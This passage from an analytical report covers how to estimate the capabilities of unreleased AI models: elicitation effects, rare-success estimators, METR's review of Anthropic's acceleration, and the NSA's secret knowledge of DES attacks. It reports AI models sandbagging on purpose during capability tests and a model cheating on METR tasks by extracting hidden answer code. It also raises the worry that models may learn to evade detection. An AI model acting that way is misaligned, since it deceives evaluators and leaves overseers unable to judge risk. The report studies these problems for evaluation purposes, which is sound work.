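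How much elicitation testers should use depends on which users they are worried about. A lone criminal may not be able to build a scaffold that a state could build easily. AISI therefore uses elicitation to represent attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing resources. Anyone rating "what Heron can do" should likewise specify the user.

The gains can be large. AISI cites research that compares them to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, with their simple scaffold, and 62.2 percent with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. Some of that gain may not carry over to other work, because the best scaffolds often include instructions designed for the benchmark.

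Pimpale and colleagues also tried predicting scores without running the models. Their most accurate method used a model's release date to predict a general measure of performance, then used that measure to predict its benchmark scores. In tests on past data, its typical error for leading models was 8 percentage points. This figure comes from different benchmarks and only a few leading models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 29-point difference between the scaffolds. Still, two analysts who disagree about a hidden model's score should first check that they are assuming the same setup.

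Testers also have to separate the effect of a setup from luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Small differences early in an attempt could lead an agent to a different strategy. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54 percent of the variance in agents' scores to differences between runs of the same configuration. Averaging five runs would reduce that share to about 19 percent.

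The same paper suggests that telling an agent more about its task may help more than choosing a stronger model or a bigger budget. A tester who gives brief, vague instructions could therefore make a good model look mediocre.

Careless elicitation can also make a score too high. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good setups whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best score will be about 2.3 points above the true average. To avoid this error, she should choose the setup using one group of tasks and report its score on another.

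### Estimating rare successes

Some dangerous tasks are so hard that a model might succeed once in a thousand attempts. Running the whole task repeatedly gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate, but at that rate, 300 attempts would have only a 26 percent chance of producing a success. Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed two ways to get an estimate from fewer attempts. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024).

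The milestone method splits a task into steps. Testers start the model at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, measure its success rate there, and multiply the rates:

chance of completing the task = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If a model passes each of three milestones 10 percent of the time, the product of the three rates is 1 in 1,000. Estimating that product from 100 attempts at each milestone gives a standard error of about 54 percent of the true value. Estimating it from 300 attempts at the whole task gives a standard error of about 183 percent.

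The method reduces variance, but it counts only one route to the answer, and a model may find another. A programmer, for example, can often fix several faults in any order. Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they counted a run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, the actual rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 percent confidence interval on one task. When they counted any run with the correct final answer, it fell outside the interval on seven, and the estimates were consistently too low. They had chosen tasks whose steps depended on one another, which should have favoured the method.

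The other method, expert best-of-N, uses human help. At each step the model proposes several actions, and an expert goes down the list from the most to the least probable and picks the first one that would make progress. If she picks number i, the estimated chance of success is multiplied by:

1 ÷ (i × (i + 1))

Even when she accepts the model's first proposal, this factor is only ½. A model that needed no help over ten steps would get an estimated success rate of (½)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the actual success rates. The method can show that a model can take a rare action, but its estimates are no use for a safety decision.

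If the model fails every milestone, the tester has no rates to multiply and can only set an upper limit. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limit depends on what happens after a failure. In its example, the model fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5 percent confidence, the model could still have a success rate of about 8.8 percent at every milestone.

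If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, like a burglar who triggers an alarm with each mistake, it must pass all four milestones in a row. The chance of this from a given start is 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006, and the overall risk stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, like a burglar who can return each night to the last door he reached, it needs only four successes in total. With the same record, the risk then stays below 1 percent for only 10 attempts.

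Both limits assume that the model is no better at any milestone in real use than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this assumption. It could be false if the model learned from its failures or held back during the test.

### When the model conceals its abilities

Models sometimes underperform on purpose. Bova and colleagues cite experiments in which Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, observed this on dangerous-capability tests. Such findings don't measure how much of a hidden ability testers could recover.

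Researchers have deliberately hidden abilities in models and then tried to recover them. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that extra training on a few good examples often restored a model's full performance. When the testers had no examples but could score the model's answers, training that rewarded good answers often worked too.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 study led by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which concealed abilities, and another team tried to identify which ones. The testers could not reliably tell the concealing models from the honest ones. Questioning alone failed when a strong model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the concealing models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved the honest models.

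That is a serious problem for someone trying to prove that a model was hiding something. It matters less to an analyst rating capability, because the higher score is the relevant one whether the model hid the ability or only needed an example. But the analyst needs permission to train the model, which outside testers often lack. A model that learns on its own to conceal an ability may also hide it in a way that is harder to undo.

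### Cheating and saturated tests

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and could not settle on a figure. It was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

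| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate of honest problem-solving, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives an estimate that includes the ability to exploit faults in the test. That ability is worrying in a model that might attack computer systems, but it is weak evidence of software engineering skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

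METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. So a tester with direct access, including to the model's private reasoning, used the same kind of evidence as an outsider would. The trend is a weak basis for ruling out a sudden jump, because forecasting from past models means assuming that the new one is not exceptional.

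METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR said it might worry more if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. An analyst who sees no cheating in a new model therefore can't assume that its test scores are more reliable than those of earlier models.

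A test also loses its value when a model solves nearly everything in it. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to find the model's limits.

Anthropic had similar trouble with Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *Going in blind*. The model had saturated all of the company's cybersecurity tests. Its scores on AI research tests had roughly reached the level above which Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out a more dangerous capability, fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its employees, who thought the model probably couldn't do this, though the company acknowledged that it was still uncertain.

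Employees who have used a model know things that no outside panel knows, but these 16 colleagues share an employer and much of the same experience. Nobody has measured how correlated their errors were, but if the correlation were 0.5, their average would be less accurate than the average of two independent estimates. They also had a commercial interest in the answer.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex at almost the same time and faced the same uncertainty, but about cyberattacks. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" risk threshold, but took precautions as if the model had. The two companies' decisions show that a method needs a rule, written before the test, for what rating to give when the result is inconclusive. They don't show that one company was more careful overall, because the two were assessing different dangers.

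Harder tests can solve part of the problem. METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to real research, but people have to score them, so the scoring is subject to the same errors as expert panels.

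### Which evidence should overrule the other

Direct and indirect methods compare roughly as follows. The entries are judgements, since real projects vary a great deal.

| | Direct testing | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Needs the model, and preferably its reasoning and permission to train it | Needs no access to the model |
| Direction of error | Usually too low, but too high after undetected cheating or on unrealistically tidy tasks | Too high when companies boast, too low when they keep quiet |
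| Cost | High for long tasks, which need computing power and skilled people | Low for public records, high for spying or inspections |
| Resistance to manipulation | Good against a developer's exaggeration, poor against a model that recognises tests | Good for large physical sites, poor for statements and anonymous leaks |
| Speed | Quick for standard benchmarks, slow for new tasks and thorough elicitation | Quick for announcements, slow for reconstructing chip supplies |

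METR's review of Anthropic's internal data fell between the two. It took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report and found that the public one understated how much development was accelerating. Outsiders' expectations may have been too low as well. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR reported about 2 times, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

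A verified success should normally overrule indirect evidence of weakness. How much a failure should count depends on the test. Suppose Heron's analyst gives a 35 percent chance that it can do a week's work alone. A quick test would detect this ability 40 percent of the time and a thorough one 90 percent of the time. Either test has a 2 percent chance of passing a model that lacks the ability, perhaps because the answer had leaked. With these invented figures, her estimate changes as follows:

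| Test | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 92% | 25% |
| Thorough | 96% | 5% |

If Heron succeeds on even a quick test, it almost certainly has the ability, but if it fails, there is still a one in four chance that it does. A failure should outweigh good indirect evidence only if it comes after repeated attempts with strong elicitation and, if concealment is a concern, extra training on correct examples.

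Indirect evidence should overrule a failed test when the evidence shows the model doing the same kind of work elsewhere. If Heron failed a quick test of day-long jobs, its three additions to a public software project would still support its level 3 rating. An anonymous claim that Heron can do a week's work would not be enough to overrule failure on a thorough test.

When a model has saturated a test, its score should set the bottom of the estimated capability range, and indirect evidence can help set the top. The same applies when scores depend heavily on how testers treat cheating. The analyst should keep the figure from the rule she chose in advance and widen the range to reflect the figures from other rules. Otherwise, she could pick whichever rule gave the result she expected.

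Test results also apply to a particular version of a model. If Northlake trains Heron for another three months, an earlier success is still evidence that Heron has the ability, unless the training has damaged it, but an earlier failure is much weaker evidence that the new version lacks it. A leak about the new version might then deserve more weight than a thorough test of the old one.

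## Cases in which the hidden capability later became known

The way to test outsiders' estimates of hidden capabilities is to compare them with facts that came out later. METR's investigation of Anthropic offers a detailed comparison of this kind for AI, although it gave METR a better-informed estimate, not a certain answer. Cryptography has older secrets, and more is publicly known about them.

### What METR found at Anthropic

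METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The blogger Zvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a few items.

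METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR did not use a formula to reach this figure. According to its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, most of the staff on the project came to this view, but they still disagreed among themselves and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

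The narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the growth of scores on Anthropic's capability index, and this part does follow a rule. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic combines about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one on each side of a break, and compares their slopes:

acceleration = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it

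The ratio depends on growth in the early period as much as in the recent one. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year since, the acceleration is 1.9. If the early period was unusually slow and the normal pace is 13, it is only about 1.5. METR lists slow early growth among the reasons its estimate may be too high, along with the index's focus on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

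In the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the technical document published with the model), Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes unreleased models. The difference between the two figures is small compared with the width of the interval. The unreleased models were more useful in helping to distinguish a faster pace from a single jump. If an index rises by 10 points a year and then jumps by 5, every later model will be 5 points above the old trend. If the pace instead doubles to 20 points a year, models will be 5 points above the old trend after six months and 10 points above it after a year.

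METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that share applies to the extra pace, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR gave very little weight to polls in which staff reported 12-fold productivity gains, because staff had put little effort into their answers and individual gains differ from company-wide gains.

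Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence, as many did. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The finding is therefore stronger evidence than a company's own statement but weaker than a test that anyone can repeat.

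### Did outsiders underestimate the speedup?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times. Zvi, who reports this, doesn't specify what Greenblatt was estimating, and people use "speedup" for at least three quantities:

- **Labour acceleration** is how much faster AI makes the staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a value of 4 as AI help that is worth as much as having all technical employees do everything four times as fast without AI.
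- **R&D speedup** is how much faster research as a whole goes. It is usually smaller, because faster staff still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.
- **Capability growth** is how fast models improve compared with an earlier period.

METR's figure of 2 is for capability growth. Kwa (2026) cites a formula of Greenblatt's that connects the other two:

R&D speedup = (labour acceleration)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

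With compute held constant, staff would need to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research. The formula puts several estimates from 2026 on one scale. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a speedup for research engineering, Kwa estimates researchers' output, and Anthropic's staff reported their own productivity. The last column treats all of these as labour acceleration, which is only roughly right.

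| Estimate | Period | Speedup of staff | Implied R&D speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Early 2026 | 1.4, rising to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic staff survey | March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Kwa, from code counts | April to June 2026 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Informal staff polls | October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |

Greenblatt's range matches the implied R&D speedup for early 2026, so he may have been estimating that quantity. If he was, METR's finding doesn't directly show that he was wrong. Capabilities could grow twice as fast while research went only 1.3 times as fast if something else had also changed, such as the computing power available for experiments. Even if both figures measure the same thing, 1.3 is at the top of his range and would not have surprised METR. The finding suggests that his range is too low but doesn't rule it out.

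The date of an estimate also matters, as Kwa's method shows. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. In a standard economic model, output is then proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of one half:

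8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well code and other work substitute for each other, and stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. If they are poor substitutes, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times the code only with an enormous speedup per hour, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and a small speedup per hour is enough to produce that much code.

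Kwa's estimate is much more sensitive to how much useful output each line of code represents. If AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough figure from an earlier METR experiment, useful output rose only 4.4-fold and the speedup falls to about 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's central estimate of the speedup is about 2.5.

He also reports earlier code counts, which were 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. The same formulas give R&D speedups of 1.3 and 1.6 for those quarters, followed by 1.8 for the second quarter. An estimate of 1.3 could therefore have been right at the end of 2025 but well out of date by the summer.

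Kwa's figure of 1.8 is also close to the part of METR's estimate that comes from AI. He published it in July, before METR's investigation began, so the match is encouraging for a method that applies a formula to a public trace. Some of the agreement is probably luck, since the two figures cover different months and measure different things. They are also not fully independent, because Kwa works at METR, though he notes that colleagues disagreed with him.

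Outsiders also had trouble finding out what Anthropic's index measured. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch's. His best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, and that progress in mathematics affects Epoch's more. Someone who correctly forecast Epoch's index could therefore still have been wrong about Anthropic's.

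Anthropic's public statements about the acceleration were cautious. Its April system card for Mythos Preview put the acceleration well short of a doubling. In May, METR criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR later found that the public version of the August report also understated the acceleration. An analyst who assumed that companies exaggerate, and so treated Anthropic's figures as an upper limit, would have underestimated it.

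### What inside information is worth

Redwood Research has also tried to estimate how much insiders know that outsiders don't. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders ask how far ahead a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to Buck as the information he would get from a job at a leading AI company. Buck's median guess is 2.5 months, similar to the median view among the company staff he asked. He already talks to many people inside the companies, so inside information would be more useful to most outsiders than to him. His estimate covers all information that would help him make AI go well, including but not limited to information about capabilities.

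Buck and Anders think the most valuable inside knowledge is about how companies train models to behave safely, followed by early knowledge of capabilities and then knowledge of new algorithms. They acknowledge that companies have sometimes kept capabilities secret for longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1 secret for about 10 months. They argue that competition has since made companies release models sooner.

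A company's employees know little about rivals' secrets, and the company keeps some information from them. Buck guesses that a technical employee gets more than half of the information that the chief executive has and someone like Buck lacks. Insiders can also misjudge what they have. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it.

METR's investigation suggests that the value of inside information is rising. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, 2.5 months now contain as much progress as five months used to. METR's staff had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, but the internal data changed most of their minds. Their understanding of what might slow progress still changed several times as they received more detail. Buck and Anders expect the gap to widen if one company gets far ahead,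 because it would have less reason to release its models.

### How far ahead the codebreakers were

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, kept a capability secret for years while outsiders guessed at it, and their guesses can now be checked. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for government and business use, with advice from the NSA. DES scrambles data using eight fixed tables of numbers, and the designers would not explain how they had chosen them. Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford found patterns in the tables and worried that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

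In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and works out the key from how the differences change inside the cipher. The technique was very effective against some other ciphers but much less so against DES. Small changes to the tables in DES would have made it far weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed that the team had known of the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. They had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. Blaze (2008) reports in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?* that insiders apparently called the attack the "tickle attack".

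The secret had lasted about 16 years. Hellman's group had correctly inferred that the tables in DES followed some hidden rule, but the rule made the cipher stronger. Unexplained patterns were about as likely with a deliberate weakness as with a deliberate defence, so they were poor evidence for either. The critics did better with their other complaint, that the key was too short. They based it on the cost of building a machine to try every key, and in 1998 such a machine found a DES key in less than three days.

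A 16-year lead in one technique didn't mean the NSA was 16 years ahead in everything. Blaze notes that Skipjack, a later NSA cipher, also held up well against new attacks. But the agency made mistakes in the first version of SHA, a method for producing digital fingerprints of files, and in the protocol for its Clipper encryption chip. DES was also weaker against linear cryptanalysis, an attack published in 1993, which suggests its designers didn't know about it.

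Blaze also describes an internal NSA paper from 1989, one year before Biham and Shamir's announcement, that presents an imaginary debate about sharing techniques with other countries. Both sides accept that public expertise is growing fast. The side against sharing relies mainly on the gap between what outsiders know in theory and what they use in practice, and seems to believe the NSA's mathematical advantage is shrinking. Blaze suspects the agency's remaining advantage is greatest where civilians do little research, such as in decoding unknown radio signals. An analyst of a secret AI project could likewise estimate the project's lead separately for each ability, and allow for a bigger lead where nobody else is working.

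### Which secrets come out

The DES secret came out after academics had found the attack themselves. Techniques that nobody has rediscovered are much less likely to appear in a list of known cases, which makes the average lead look shorter than it is. Suppose an agency discovers many secret techniques in the same year, and outsiders rediscover them at random, at a constant rate that gives an average lead of 20 years. After 20 years, outsiders will have rediscovered 63 percent of them, with an average lead of only 8.4 years. A historian who averaged these known cases would get less than half the true figure. She could correct for this by counting each remaining secret as a lead of at least 20 years, but she wouldn't know how many remained.

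Official disclosure has similar gaps. Schneier (2025), in *The NSA's "Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)"*, reports that the NSA has released this internal history twice, and that the second version is still heavily redacted, though slightly less than the first. One of his readers noticed that the NSA had left the index intact. Page 13 is completely blank, but the index lists its topics, including Alan Turing and the German cipher that the British called Tunny, so outsiders can tell what the page covers but not what the NSA could do.

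AI companies usually choose whether to disclose their secrets. Anthropic invited METR, and the investigation covered no other developer. Companies whose research hasn't accelerated have little reason to invite anyone, and companies with more alarming results have a reason to refuse, so applying METR's factor of 2 to the whole industry would be a mistake. Anthropic's incentives were mixed. KSL reports that it was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress, but its chief executive was also calling on the industry to slow down. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them.

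Some AI models are never released, just as some techniques are never rediscovered. An analyst who checks her past estimates only against released models will not learn how well she judges unreleased ones, which may include both failures and the most dangerous successes.

### A direct test on hidden AI systems

None of these cases compares a rule-bound method with free judgement under equal conditions. Kwa used a formula, but he and Greenblatt may have been answering different questions with different information. A fair comparison would need withheld scores, sealed readings and random assignment:

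1. Several developers agree to take part before anyone knows how their next models will score. They also agree to disclose the scores on a fixed date, whether or not they release the models.
2. Independent testers run each finished model on a set of tasks under stated conditions. They lock the scores away and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which will later prove that nobody has changed it.
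3. A separate team that hasn't seen the scores collects the public evidence about each model into a file, which it closes on the day of the test.
4. The organisers randomly assign analysts either to free judgement or to a stepwise scale with minimum standards of evidence. Both groups get the same files, the same time and equally long training.
5. Each analyst submits sealed probabilities that the model will pass each of several thresholds, before discussing it with anyone. Analysts who use the scale also record a level.
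6. After the disclosure date, the organisers calculate Brier scores and separate bias from noise, following a plan they published in advance.

Some people may already have the necessary access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This arrangement is separate from the investigation of Anthropic's research speed.

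The organisers should also enter a simple formula that takes the developer's latest public model and adds its usual lead. If neither group of analysts can beat the formula, it matters little which group did better. Company staff could also submit sealed forecasts, and comparing these with the outsiders' forecasts would measure how much inside information improves accuracy. The organisers could then give new groups of outsiders files with cutoff dates one, two or three months later, and see how much later the cutoff must be for outsiders to match the insiders. That would replace Buck's guess of 2.5 months with a measurement, at least for capabilities.

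The number of models matters more than the number of analysts, because analysts who judge the same model see the same misleading evidence. Suppose the scale's advantage in Brier score varies across models with a standard deviation of 0.05. With one model, the standard error of the average advantage cannot fall below 0.05, however many analysts take part. With 25 models and plenty of analysts, it falls to about 0.01, which gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.028. But the short forecasting course improved Brier scores by only about 8 percent, or 0.016 on a score of 0.20. Detecting an advantage that small would take about 77 models, so the experiment would have to run for years or be limited to detecting large effects.

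Researchers could run a cheaper version in which the analysts are language models whose training data ended before the systems in question came out. Dozens of past releases could then serve as cases, but the results might not hold for people. Another version could use models in which researchers have hidden an ability, as in the sandbagging experiments. Researchers would then know the correct answer immediately, although a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one a model conceals by itself.

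Developers would be asked to disclose less for the full version than for METR's investigation. In a public post that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish objected to sharing exactly what drives Anthropic's speedup, and benchmark scores that are several months old reveal very little about that.
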